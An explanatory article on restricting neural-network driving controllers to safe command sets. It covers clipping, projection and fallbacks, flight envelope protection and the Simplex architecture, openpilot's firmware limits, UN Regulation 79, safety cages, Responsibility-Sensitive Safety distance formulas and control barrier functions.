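# Bounding a neural network's driving commands to a safe set: methods, verification and costs

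## What it means to bound a driving network's outputs

A learned controller is a neural network that turns sensor data, or a description of the scene, into driving commands or a planned path. Bounding such a controller means restricting the commands the car receives to a set that engineers have judged safe beforehand. The car receives the network's command unchanged if it lies inside the set, and a different command from the set otherwise. Aircraft designers and factory-control engineers developed this idea before deep learning, for human pilots and for software they could not fully check.

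### One step of the control loop

A computer-driven car repeats a short cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar or other sensors take measurements, the network turns them into a command, such as a steering rate and an acceleration, and the steering motor, throttle and brakes carry it out. The car moves a little, so the next cycle starts from a slightly different scene. *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) describes some networks that map observations straight to low-level commands, and others that output only a target, such as a desired acceleration, for a conventional controller to reach.

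Every driving network's output layer already limits the commands it can give. ALVINN, a road-following network that Pomerleau built in 1989, had 30 output neurons, one for each possible steering action, so it could not steer more sharply than the sharpest of those 30. This limit did little for safety, because the network could command the sharpest turn anywhere, including where that turn would take the vehicle off the road.

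Training normally keeps the network from issuing such a command. In supervised learning, the network learns from recorded scenes, each paired with the command a human driver gave there. Kuutti and colleagues point to a weakness: the network's errors affect the next scene on the road but not during training. A small steering error can lead to a scene unlike the recorded ones, where further mistakes are more likely. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, add that such failures come without warning, since nothing in a bad command distinguishes it from a good one.

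Testing will catch a network's frequent bad commands, but rare ones are harder to catch. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on safety filters, gives commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. Whether cars should meet the same threshold is an open question, but it illustrates how much testing a very low failure rate would require. If failures occur at a constant rate, *T* hours of driving without one show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/*T*, a bound that never reaches zero. Showing a rate below one in a billion hours would therefore take about three billion failure-free hours, or 34 years for ten thousand cars driving nonstop. The same fleet could test for a rate a thousand times higher in about twelve days, which is feasible, but the result would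 apply only to that version of the network on the roads where the fleet drove, and the count would restart after retraining.

A bound avoids this sum, because the argument for it never mentions the network. Engineers have to verify the bound, and Hobbs and colleagues note that they need not repeat the work when someone changes the controller. (They also warn against using a bound as a substitute for having any confidence in the controller itself.)

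### The safe set and three ways to enforce it

Write *x* for the state of the car and its surroundings at one moment: speed, position, distance to the car ahead. Write *u*_des for the command that the network outputs and *u*_act for the command that reaches the actuators. The safe set *U*(*x*) contains the commands that engineers allow in state *x*. The requirement is then

*u*_act ∈ *U*(*x*), at every step and for every *u*_des.

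The envelope is the rule that assigns a safe set to each state. It can assign the same set to every state or depend on everything the sensors measure. A safety filter between the network and the actuators usually enforces the envelope. *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines a safety filter as a supervisory scheme that monitors the system continuously and adjusts its planned actions when necessary. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the filter must first keep the system safe and, subject to that, keep *u*_act as close as possible to *u*_des.

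If a driving network's command is a single acceleration, the safe set might run from −4 m/s² (firm braking) to 2 m/s². When the network outputs 3, the system can respond in three basic ways. Clipping replaces the command with the limit it exceeded, which gives 2. Projection picks the value in the safe set nearest to 3, which is also 2. A fallback discards the command and runs a prepared manoeuvre, usually braking, which here gives −4.

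Clipping and projection always agree when the safe set is a single interval, but they can differ when it has a gap. Suppose a car is near a junction and a lorry is approaching from the side. The car can stop short of the junction if it brakes at 3 or more, and it can clear the junction first if it accelerates at 1 or more, but anything in between puts it in the lorry's path. The network outputs −0.5, which falls in this unsafe range.

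| Safe set | Network's command | Clipping to the outer limits | Projection | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| −4 to −3, or 1 to 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 (still unsafe) | 1 | −4 |

With projection, the car accelerates through the junction, while with the fallback it stops before it. Both are safe if the safe set is right. The choice of method also matters for two-dimensional commands. Steering and braking use the same tyre grip, so clipping each one separately can leave a combination that the tyres cannot deliver.

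Each response has drawbacks. Clipping cuts outputs off sharply, so engineers sometimes replace it with a smooth function such as tanh, which keeps every output between −1 and 1 but also changes a harmless 0.5 to 0.46. A fallback is abrupt, and Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that intervenes only by braking at full force. It may also switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set, which they call chatter. Kalisiak and van de Panne, in *Approximate Safety Enforcement Using Computed Viability Envelopes*, found that looking further ahead softens the correction, just as a driver who sees an obstacle early can steer around it gently. However, the filter then acts on situations that might have resolved themselves.

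### A bound on commands is not a bound on states

A car can crash even when every command is inside the safe set. Suppose it has the same acceleration limits of −4 and 2 m/s² and is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a stationary vehicle 60 metres ahead. The network brakes as hard as the limits permit. Stopping from speed *v* at deceleration *b* takes *v*²/2*b* metres, which is 78 metres here, so the car hits the vehicle at about 12 m/s. The bound made the outcome worse in this case, because braking at 6 m/s² would have stopped the car in 52 metres.

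A collision is a property of the state, and commands affect the state only with a delay. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, because an action that violates no constraint now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. Kalisiak and van de Panne describe the boundary of those states as a set of "points of no return". In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is unsafe even though it has not hit anything.

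A bound on states has to exclude both collisions and the states from which a collision is unavoidable. For a car that can brake at *b* with *d* metres of clear road before a stationary obstacle, the safe states are those with *v*² ≤ 2*bd*. A car that starts in a safe state and brakes at *b* remains in the safe set, a property control theorists call forward invariance. The bound on states yields a bound on commands if each step allows only the commands after which the inequality still holds. With *b* = 4 m/s² and a control step of a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 25 m/s with 200 metres of clear road can use any acceleration from −4 to 2 m/s². With 80 metres, the safe range shrinks to between −4 and about −1 m/s². For cases where no formula exists, Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter that simulates the fallback manoeuvre from the state the command would lead to, and passes the command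 only if the simulation ends safely.

The two bounds also need different information. Checking that an acceleration lies between −4 and 2 takes only the number itself, while checking *v*² ≤ 2*bd* takes correct values for the speed, the distance and the deceleration that the brakes and road surface allow. The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which such assumptions are meant to hold. Borquez and Fisac include in it the vehicle's dynamics, the size of any disturbances and the perception system. They write that outside this domain the filter keeps acting but guarantees nothing. If packed snow allows only 3 m/s² instead of 4, the car at 80 metres needs 104 metres to stop, but the filter's inequality still holds with *b* = 4.

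### What "predictable" means

Bounding a driving network's outputs makes a car predictable to the extent that people can know in advance what it cannot do, which is weaker than knowing what it will do. If acceleration is limited to between −4 and 2 m/s², a car moving at 25 m/s will, one second later, be moving at between 21 and 27 m/s and will have covered between 23 and 26 metres, whatever network is driving. After five seconds the ranges are 5 to 35 m/s and 75 to 150 metres. The bound therefore limits the car's motion much more tightly over the next moment than over the next manoeuvre, and people cannot tell from it which of the permitted motions the car will make.

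Under projection, the corrected command depends on the network's output, while a fallback does the same thing each time. Hobbs and colleagues report that this consistency helped with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. When the system predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it always rolls the wings level and pulls up. Pilots knew the manoeuvre from their training and liked it. In May 2016 the system recovered an aircraft whose student pilot had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g.

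### Flight envelopes and the Simplex architecture

Bounds of this kind became familiar in aircraft with electronic flight controls, which have a computer between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. Flight envelope protection lets the computer keep the aircraft within its structural and aerodynamic limits even if the pilot demands more. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2023), this protection is meant to make the aircraft less likely to enter a hazardous state, whether or not the pilot commanded it. The FAA says the protection on the Airbus A321neo XLR prevents a stall, so the aircraft needs no stall warning in normal flight.

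The regulator also limits how tight the bound may be. The FAA's (2014) conditions for the Embraer EMB-550, a business jet, required the limiter to let the pilot reach at least 2.5 g with the flight controls in their normal state and the high-lift devices retracted. An aircraft that cannot pull up hard enough is also dangerous. The designers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

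Newer filters are still being tested on aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, fitted a modified F-16 with one that blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. In fourteen scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and position, including when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. However, the commands came from a human pilot rather than a neural network, and the limits were simpler to define than a safe gap to a cyclist.

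The Simplex architecture came from industrial software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted factories to be able to install better control programs without risking a bug that would stop production. Simplex pairs two different controllers, because running several copies of one controller and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the upgrade has no effect, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the upgrade stops production. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lists the parts as a high-performance controller, a high-assurance controller, and a decision module that switches to the second when the first may cause unsafe behaviour.

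Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two sorting programs, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. The fast program runs first, and the slow one takes over if the result is out of order, which is easy to check, or if time runs out. The list therefore always comes out sorted. Driving and flying commands are harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha instead checks only whether a simple backup controller could still handle the state that the command would lead to. He cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

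*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues use a neural network as the supervised controller, which corresponds to the learner. They also let the network regain control after an intervention. In the traditional design the simple controller keeps control permanently, which is impractical on a motorway, where a car may need to brake once and then continue.

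### Four views and what divides them

Engineers disagree about where the bound on a driving network should sit, and whether there should be one. Some favour fixed limits on steering and acceleration, as in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Others want safe sets that change with the situation, and derive them from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of formulas for safe distances and proper responses in traffic, or from control barrier functions, which restrict how fast a measure of safety may fall. A third group builds the limits into the network itself, so that it cannot output an unsafe command and needs no separate filter. A fourth group relies on training, and expects a well-trained network to handle situations that the designers of any bound failed to foresee.

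These views differ on four questions. What can anyone prove about a bounded car, and under which assumptions? What happens when a sensor, a road surface or another driver breaks those assumptions? How much does the bound reduce driving performance, through needless braking or manoeuvres the car can no longer make? And is bounded driving predictable to the people in the car and around it?

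## Fixed limits on steering and acceleration

The simplest way to bound a driving network is to use the same safe set in every situation. Engineers set maximum values for steering, acceleration and braking, and limits on how fast each may change. A short program between the network and the car enforces them. Supporters argue that nobody has to trust the network, because the program is small enough to test thoroughly.

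The main example is openpilot, from the company comma.ai, which runs on a device that owners add to an ordinary car. It keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver watches the road.

### How openpilot enforces its limits

comma.ai's *Safety* page sets two main requirements. The driver must be able to take back control immediately, by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react safely. Neither requirement mentions obstacles, traffic lights or other vehicles.

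A small circuit board called panda enforces both. It sits between the openpilot device and the CAN bus, the network over which a car's computers exchange messages, so every command passes through it. comma.ai's post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains that panda's firmware keeps a variable called "controls_allowed". Turning on cruise control makes it true, and cancelling cruise control or touching the brake makes it false. While it is false, panda sends no control messages to the car.

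To meet the second requirement, the firmware limits what the messages may contain. In a car that takes steering commands as torque, it can limit the torque, how fast it changes, and how much openpilot may apply against the driver's effort. openpilot uses only the messages that the manufacturer designed for driver assistance, and the car's steering unit also limits how much torque those messages can command.

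The enforcement code is written in C, and *openpilot Documentation* describes software tests of the code and tests on real hardware. Each car brand has at least one set of safety logic, which its supported models usually share. According to *Welcome to panda*, developers compile this logic into the firmware. People who publish modified versions of openpilot may change the logic, but comma.ai requires them to keep and pass all the safety tests and to stop using the openpilot name.

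comma.ai concludes that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, or on anything else running on the same device. It invites users to change the models, the tuning and the sensors, provided they leave panda and the driver monitoring alone. Functional safety is the car industry's term for protection against malfunctioning electronics, and in that sense the claim is sound, because the firmware applies the same limits to whatever the network outputs.

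The claim is also narrow, and comma.ai can do without trusting the network only because it relies on the driver. If the network fails to notice a stopped lorry, comma.ai treats this as poor quality, not a safety fault, because the driver is supposed to brake. Its post adds a third principle, that the driver must always be paying attention. Software separate from the panda firmware checks this.

### How far a fault can move the car

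For its numerical limits, comma.ai cites the standards ISO 11270 for lane keeping and ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control. The *Safety* page does not reproduce the standards' figures. For steering, it reports only that the lateral limits "translate to 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to achieve a 1m lateral deviation".

comma.ai's 2018 instructions for adding new cars allowed accelerations from −3.5 to 2 m/s². One second of unwanted braking at the lower limit leaves a car 1.75 m behind where it would otherwise have been, and one second of unwanted acceleration at the upper limit puts it 1 m ahead. Some developers also limit how quickly acceleration can change. For example, sunnypilot, a modified version of openpilot, clips the rate of change with an equation from ISO 15622, according to its documentation, *hyundai longitudinal tuning*.

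Readers can check the steering figure against UN Regulation 79 (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe [UNECE], 2019), a public legal text that European countries apply when they approve new car models. The regulation allows a lane-keeping system in a passenger car a sideways acceleration of at most 3 m/s². It also limits sideways jerk, the rate at which that acceleration changes, to 5 m/s³ averaged over half a second.

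Suppose a fault on a straight road makes the car steer as hard as these limits allow. At a constant sideways acceleration *a*, the car moves

*y* = ½*at*²

in *t* seconds. At 3 m/s² it has therefore moved 1 m after √(2/3) = 0.82 seconds. This assumes that the full acceleration arrives instantly. If it instead builds up at a steady 5 m/s³, it takes 0.6 seconds to reach 3 m/s². The car moves *jt*³/6 in that time, where *j* is the jerk, which comes to only 0.18 m, and by then it is drifting sideways at 0.9 m/s. The remaining 0.82 m takes another 0.50 seconds, which makes 1.10 seconds in all.

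comma.ai's 0.9 seconds lies between these two results. The averaging in the UN rule can account for the difference. An average of 5 m/s³ over half a second lets the acceleration rise by 2.5 m/s² in that half second, and the whole rise may come at the start. The worst fault within the rule would jump straight to 2.5 m/s², hold it for half a second and then jump to 3. It would move the car 1 m in 0.88 seconds, which rounds to the documented figure. The *Safety* page does not show its working, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but 0.9 seconds is at least consistent with the UN limits.

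The table gives the times for two other distances. In a lane 3.5 m wide, the middle of a centred car must move 1.75 m, half the lane's width, to reach the lane marking. The side of a car 1.8 m wide reaches it after 0.85 m.

| Sideways distance | 3 m/s² at once, no jerk limit | Jerk averaging 5 m/s³ over half a second, worst case | Jerk of a steady 5 m/s³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 m (side of the car reaches the marking) | 0.75 s | 0.81 s | 1.03 s |
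| 1 m | 0.82 s | 0.88 s | 1.10 s |
| 1.75 m (half a lane) | 1.08 s | 1.15 s | 1.37 s |

A driver has less time than this to react, because the car keeps drifting after the driver takes over. Once it has drifted 1 m, it is moving sideways at about 2.4 m/s, and stopping that drift at 3 m/s² takes nearly another metre. If the driver starts steering back after one second, as hard as the car steered away, the car ends up about 1.5 m off course with a steady build-up and 2.6 m in the worst case under the averaged rule. Its side crosses the marking in both cases. The deviation will often be smaller, because drivers can steer back harder than that and a hand already on the wheel resists the fault from the start.

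The jerk limit matters more in a bend than on a straight road. A car turning left with a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² can switch to 3 m/s² to the right, a change of 6 m/s², without breaking the acceleration limit. If the switch is instant, the car is 1 m off its path after 0.58 seconds. With a steady jerk of 5 m/s³, the car takes 1.06 seconds to move that far, about the same as on a straight road.

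### UN Regulation 79 and its effects on cars

UN Regulation 79 makes the same idea a condition for selling a car. Its stated aims are to keep the driver able to steer and to avoid unexpected vehicle behaviour. Besides the limits on acceleration and jerk, it requires that a driver can override the steering with no more than 50 newtons of force. On a steering wheel 38 cm across, that force produces a torque of 9.5 newton-metres, about three times the 3 newton-metres that comma.ai set as its target in 2018.

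The regulation also requires manufacturers to set the system's maximum sideways acceleration to at least 0.8 m/s² between 100 and 130 km/h, because a system that can hardly steer is of little use on a motorway. The FAA similarly required the Embraer jet's limiter to leave the pilot at least 2.5 g.

In a bend, the limit on sideways acceleration also limits speed. A car travelling at speed *v* around a bend of radius *R* accelerates sideways at *v*²/*R*, so with a limit of 3 m/s² it can take a bend of 100 m radius at no more than 62 km/h. At 80 km/h, the tightest bend it can hold has a radius of about 165 m. A car going too fast for the bend has to slow down, hand over to the driver or leave its lane. If the system reaches its limit and a front tyre starts to cross the lane marking, UNECE requires the system to keep assisting and warn the driver.

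In 2019, a software update in Europe reduced how far Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, could turn the steering wheel. Tesla warned in the release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla nerfs Autopilot in Europe due to new regulations*, that this "may reduce Autosteer's ability to complete sharp turns". It confirmed to Electrek that it had made the change to comply with Regulation 79. Slashdot's *Tesla Is Nerfing Autopilot In Europe To Comply With New Regulations* relayed a more direct warning from CNET that the car might fail to follow a curve or stay in its lane, requiring the driver to act.

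Lane changes have tighter limits. The system may add at most 1 m/s² to the sideways acceleration that the bend already requires. It must begin the manoeuvre between three and five seconds after the driver signals, and finish it less than five seconds after beginning. (The Drive's *Tesla Limits Autopilot In Europe Due To New UN/ECE Regulations* combined the two periods and reported that the car must finish within five seconds of signalling.) The system must cancel the manoeuvre if no gap opens in the next lane in time.

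Steven Peeters, a Belgian Model S owner who campaigns against the rules, told Teslarati that his car swerved back to the middle of its lane at the five-second mark. He also said it slowed sharply in some turns. This is only one person's account, and the regulation requires the car to cancel the lane change, not to return abruptly. Still, it suggests that a fixed time limit can make a car surprise the people around it.

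Manufacturers tried to have the limits relaxed. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2019) records a proposal from AVERE, an electric-vehicle association, to allow a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² at speeds up to 80 km/h, provided there was no heavy rain and the temperature was above 4°C. This would have raised the maximum speed on the 100-metre bend from 62 to 72 km/h. The weather conditions matter because 4 m/s² needs a third more grip than 3 m/s², so the car would have needed information about the road to use the higher limit safely.

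AVERE supported its case with fleet data and a driving demonstration that Tesla organised. The Dutch representative replied that the manufacturer's problems came from its design choices, not the regulation. The UN working party remained divided. The European Commission, the United Kingdom and South Korea were in favour, while Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway expressed concerns.

AVERE's revised proposal would have let cars exceed the 3 m/s² limit by 40% for up to two seconds when a bend tightened unexpectedly. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020), the aim was to avoid behaviour that might confuse the driver or following vehicles, but the Netherlands objected that drivers might misunderstand what the system was doing and rely on it too much. Both sides were arguing about predictability, but AVERE meant that the car should follow the road smoothly, while the Netherlands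 worried that drivers would lose track of where the system's abilities end. AVERE withdrew the proposal in 2021.

UN Regulation 171, a newer regulation for driver-assistance systems, keeps the limits of 3 m/s² and 5 m/s³ (EUR-Lex). Tesla has asked to exceed the 3 m/s² limit with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a neural-network system that drives while a person supervises. In *Article 39*, its safety case for European approval, Tesla argues that a network trained to imitate good human driving does not fit rule-based regulation, and that the limits prevent the network from taking safe actions it has learned.

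Tesla reports that FSD reached 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration 55–75% less often than people driving Teslas with active safety features. But people sometimes corner fast on purpose, and Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic, weather or time of day. The figure also describes normal driving, while the limit is meant to contain rare wrong commands. If FSD seldom reaches 3 m/s², the limit would seldom interfere with it, which weakens the case for an exemption unless those few occasions include emergencies.

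The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026, the first approval in Europe, according to CNA's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe*. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that RDW has since accepted Tesla's request to reduce the fixed margin by which FSD may exceed the speed limit. On a 50 km/h road, the maximum falls from 75 to 55 km/h. EU member states may vote on wider approval on 15 December 2026, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

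### What fixed limits leave to the driver

The main objection to fixed limits is that they don't account for traffic. A network can stay within these limits while steering gently towards a cyclist, holding its speed at a red light or failing to brake for a queue. At a sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s², a sixth of the UN limit, a car still moves 1 m to the side in two seconds.

UNECE's rules for lane changes go beyond fixed limits, because whether the system may change lanes depends on traffic in the target lane. It must not start a lane change if a vehicle approaching in that lane would have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay one second behind. If the car is travelling at 100 km/h and the approaching vehicle at 130 km/h, the required gap is about 43 m.

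Supporters of fixed limits reply that an attentive driver can handle the dangers the limits miss. openpilot is a level 2 system, meaning it steers and controls speed while a person supervises. comma.ai argues that doing nothing is always a safe option in such a system. If panda blocks a command, the driver takes over, so comma.ai's filter needs no fallback manoeuvre like the one in the F-16's ground-collision system.

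This is a reasonable division of work when the driver is watching. The limits prevent sudden movements that a person could not correct in time, and the person corrects slower mistakes, which are easier to anticipate. But this arrangement depends heavily on the driver's attention, and comma.ai calls an alert driver necessary but not sufficient. Regulation 79 allows 15 seconds without hands on the wheel before a visual warning and 30 seconds before an audible one, and the system may then keep steering for up to 30 seconds more. A driver can therefore have both hands off the wheel for a minute, while the steering limits allow about a second to correct a sudden fault.

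Doing nothing is also safe only if someone takes over. If the steering cuts out in a bend at a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², and the wheels straighten at once, the car leaves its path as fast as it would in a sudden swerve on a straight road. Its side reaches the lane marking after 0.75 seconds. In 2018, comma.ai required that a loss of steering in a turn leave the driver at least a second to react.

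The reply fails completely for a driverless car. Openpilot's first requirement has no meaning because nobody is there to press the brake. The second loses its purpose because it protects a driver's time to react, and limiting how fast a car drifts towards a wall does not make it safer if nobody corrects the drift. A braking limit can also turn a safe stop into a crash, as in the earlier example of the stationary vehicle 60 metres ahead, and a driverless car has no driver to brake harder than openpilot's limit of 3.5 m/s².

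Regulators added different duties when they allowed a system to drive without constant supervision. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways, and UNECE describes the activated system as in primary control of the vehicle. The car must measure the distance to the vehicle ahead, adjust its speed to avoid a collision and stop behind a stationary vehicle. These duties require limits that depend on the positions and speeds of other vehicles.

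## Safe sets that change with the traffic situation

Supporters of situation-dependent bounds want the safe set to exclude collisions, so it has to change with the car's speed and the gaps around it. It also has to depend on assumptions about other drivers, because their actions partly determine the gap two seconds from now. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, argue that learned controllers in open environments need provable safety mechanisms of this kind that act while the system runs.

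### Safety cages

In *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues built a simple version for a network that controls the accelerator and brake on a motorway. Their filter, which they call a safety cage, monitors time headway and time to collision. Time headway is the gap to the car ahead divided by the following car's speed. Time to collision is the same gap divided by the speed at which it is closing.

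The filter needs to check both time to collision and headway. If two cars travel at 30 m/s only 15 m apart, the gap is not closing, so the time to collision is infinite, but the headway is half a second and the rear driver could not react in time if the front car braked. If a car travelling at 30 m/s is 60 m behind one travelling at 20 m/s, the headway is a comfortable 2 seconds, but at their current speeds the cars will collide in 6 seconds.

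When either measure indicates too high a risk, the cage sets a minimum amount of braking. The network's output runs from −1 on the brake to 1 on the accelerator, and the car receives

*y* = min(*y*_network, *y*_cage).

The cage clips the network's command as a fixed limit would, but the cage's limit changes with the traffic. If the network outputs 0.3 while the limit is −0.4, the car brakes at −0.4. If the network is already braking harder, at −0.7, its command passes unchanged.

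Kuutti and colleagues trained two networks to imitate a simulator's built-in driver, which keeps a headway of 2 seconds. One network had three hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the other had a single hidden layer of ten. They left the smaller network poorly tuned so that the cages would have something to correct. In the two hours of training data, the car ahead never braked harder than 2 m/s² and the road was always dry. The tests added slippery roads and, about once an hour, an emergency stop at 3 to 6 m/s².

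| Controller (ten simulated hours each) | Collisions | Commands changed | Shortest headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network with cages | 0 | 0 | 1.74 s |
| Small network without cages | 6 | – | 0 s |
| Small network with cages | 0 | 360 | 0.78 s |
| Small network with cages, retrained | 0 | 198 | 1.15 s |

In the emergency stops that Kuutti and colleagues describe, the small network began to slow down, then accelerated into the car ahead when its inputs were unlike any in its training. The cages prevented every such crash, intervening for a total of 14.4 seconds. For the last row, the researchers added the cages' corrections to the training data, which nearly halved the number of interventions.

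The results are encouraging, but the ten hours of testing contained only about ten emergency stops. A filter that fails in a quarter of such stops would still have about a one in eighteen chance of getting through all ten without a crash. Kuutti and colleagues took their risk thresholds from earlier traffic studies and tuned them until collisions stopped and needless interventions were rare. This tuning doesn't show that the thresholds would prevent a collision if the car ahead braked at 8 m/s² instead of 6.

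### The RSS following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces tuned thresholds with a calculation. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a driver-assistance and self-driving technology company, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS aims to guarantee that the car never causes a collision. It does not try to guarantee that nobody will hit the car, because that is impossible in some situations, such as driving in the middle lane of a busy motorway with other cars on every side.

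Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) draws on the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care not to harm others. A driver who prepared for everything other people might do could not drive at all, so drivers make reasonable assumptions about how badly others will behave, which RSS expresses as numbers.

For a car following another in the same lane, the worst case is that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the assumptions allow. The rear car takes some time ρ to react and may be accelerating at up to *a* throughout that time. It then brakes at *b*_r or harder. If the rear car starts at speed *v*_r, it travels

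*v*_r ρ + ½*a*ρ²

before it reacts, by which time its speed has risen to *v*_r + *a*ρ. Stopping from there takes another (*v*_r + *a*ρ)²/2*b*_r. The front car, starting at *v*_f and braking at *b*_f, stops in *v*_f²/2*b*_f. The rear car needs enough room for the difference:

*d*_min = *v*_r ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*_r + *a*ρ)²/2*b*_r − *v*_f²/2*b*_f,

or zero if the result is negative.

In an example with two cars travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 1 second and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 31 m while reacting and 128 m while stopping from 32 m/s. The front car stops in 56 m. The safe distance is therefore about 103 m, a headway of 3.4 seconds.

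If the reaction time is half a second and both cars brake at 6 m/s², the same formula gives about 20 m, or 0.7 seconds. In the table, one assumption changes at a time to show where the difference comes from.

| Assumptions | Safe distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| Reaction 1 s, rear car brakes at 4, front car at 8 | 103 m |
| Reaction 0.5 s | 79 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 | 60 m |
| Front car brakes at 6 | 84 m |
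| All three changes | 20 m |

The required gap depends most on the rear car's own brakes, which its manufacturer also knows best. The manufacturer cannot know how hard the front car will brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if the rear car were designed to assume that the front car could brake without limit, it would have to treat every moving car as stationary, which would require a gap of 159 m in the first example.

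The derivation holds only if the rear car's assumed braking is no stronger than the front car's. It compares the two cars when both have stopped, but if the rear car brakes harder, they may be closest before then. Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that can brake at no more than 4 m/s², again at 30 m/s with a 1-second reaction time. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the car would stop well short of where the lorry stops. But the gap shrinks by 7.5 m before the car has slowed to the lorry's speed, so a car 5 m behind would hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state the condition in their proof, and a filter that uses the formula has to check it.

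### The proper response

In most situations, RSS leaves the network free to choose any command. Once the gap falls below *d*_min, RSS classes the situation as dangerous and requires a "proper response" from the rear car. During the reaction time ρ, the car may still accelerate at up to *a*. It must then brake at *b*_r or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. A stationary car in a dangerous situation must not start moving.

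The front car, in turn, must not brake harder than *b*_f while the gap behind it is too short. If both cars keep to these rules, they cannot collide. The proof is by induction over time. A collision can happen only in a dangerous situation, and every dangerous situation begins when the gap equals the safe distance. From that gap, the proper response is by definition enough to avoid a crash, so the car reaches the next safe moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later proved the rule for following another car with a computer theorem prover.

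The required braking is firm but usually short. In the 103 m example, slowing by 1 m/s reduces the required distance by about 9 m, so a car that is a metre too close needs to brake only briefly. Passengers would still notice going from cruising to braking at 4 m/s² when the car ahead is 100 m away and driving normally.

RSS applies the same reasoning to sideways movement, assuming that each of two neighbouring cars might steer towards the other for the reaction time and then take some distance to stop drifting. With a reaction time of half a second, and sideways acceleration and braking of 1 m/s², each car needs 0.25 m, so they must keep half a metre between them plus a small allowance for wobble. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car in the next lane drifts over, both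 cars must stop moving towards each other. A car that closes in from behind must brake.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add rules for oncoming traffic, junctions and blocked views. A car with the right of way must still avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. It must also brake or move aside, as far as its duties to other road users allow, if a neighbouring car breaks the rules by continuing to drift.

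The duties never conflict on roads where all lanes run in parallel. A car calculates the maximum acceleration each neighbour allows and uses the lowest. This depends on the rules not requiring a car to speed up when someone approaches quickly from behind, because it could then have to accelerate and brake at once. Routes that cross or merge can produce such contradictions, and RSS handles them with definitions based on who has priority.

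Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values of ρ, *a*, *b*_r and *b*_f, since these define what a driver may reasonably expect of others. IEEE 2846, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that developers of a safety model have to consider, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake and how long a driver may take to respond. It doesn't set numerical values for them, so two manufacturers could both follow the standard and keep distances as different as 103 m and 20 m.

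### Control barrier functions

RSS changes abruptly from allowing everything to requiring firm braking, whereas control barrier functions tighten the limit gradually. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) credit Wieland and colleagues with the idea of control barrier functions and Ames and colleagues with later refining it.

An engineer chooses a function *h* of the state that is zero or more wherever the state is safe. The filter then allows only commands for which

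d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*,

where γ is a positive number called the decay rate. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero. If the condition always holds, *h* after *t* seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−γ*t*), which is never negative. The car therefore stays among the safe states, whatever the network does.

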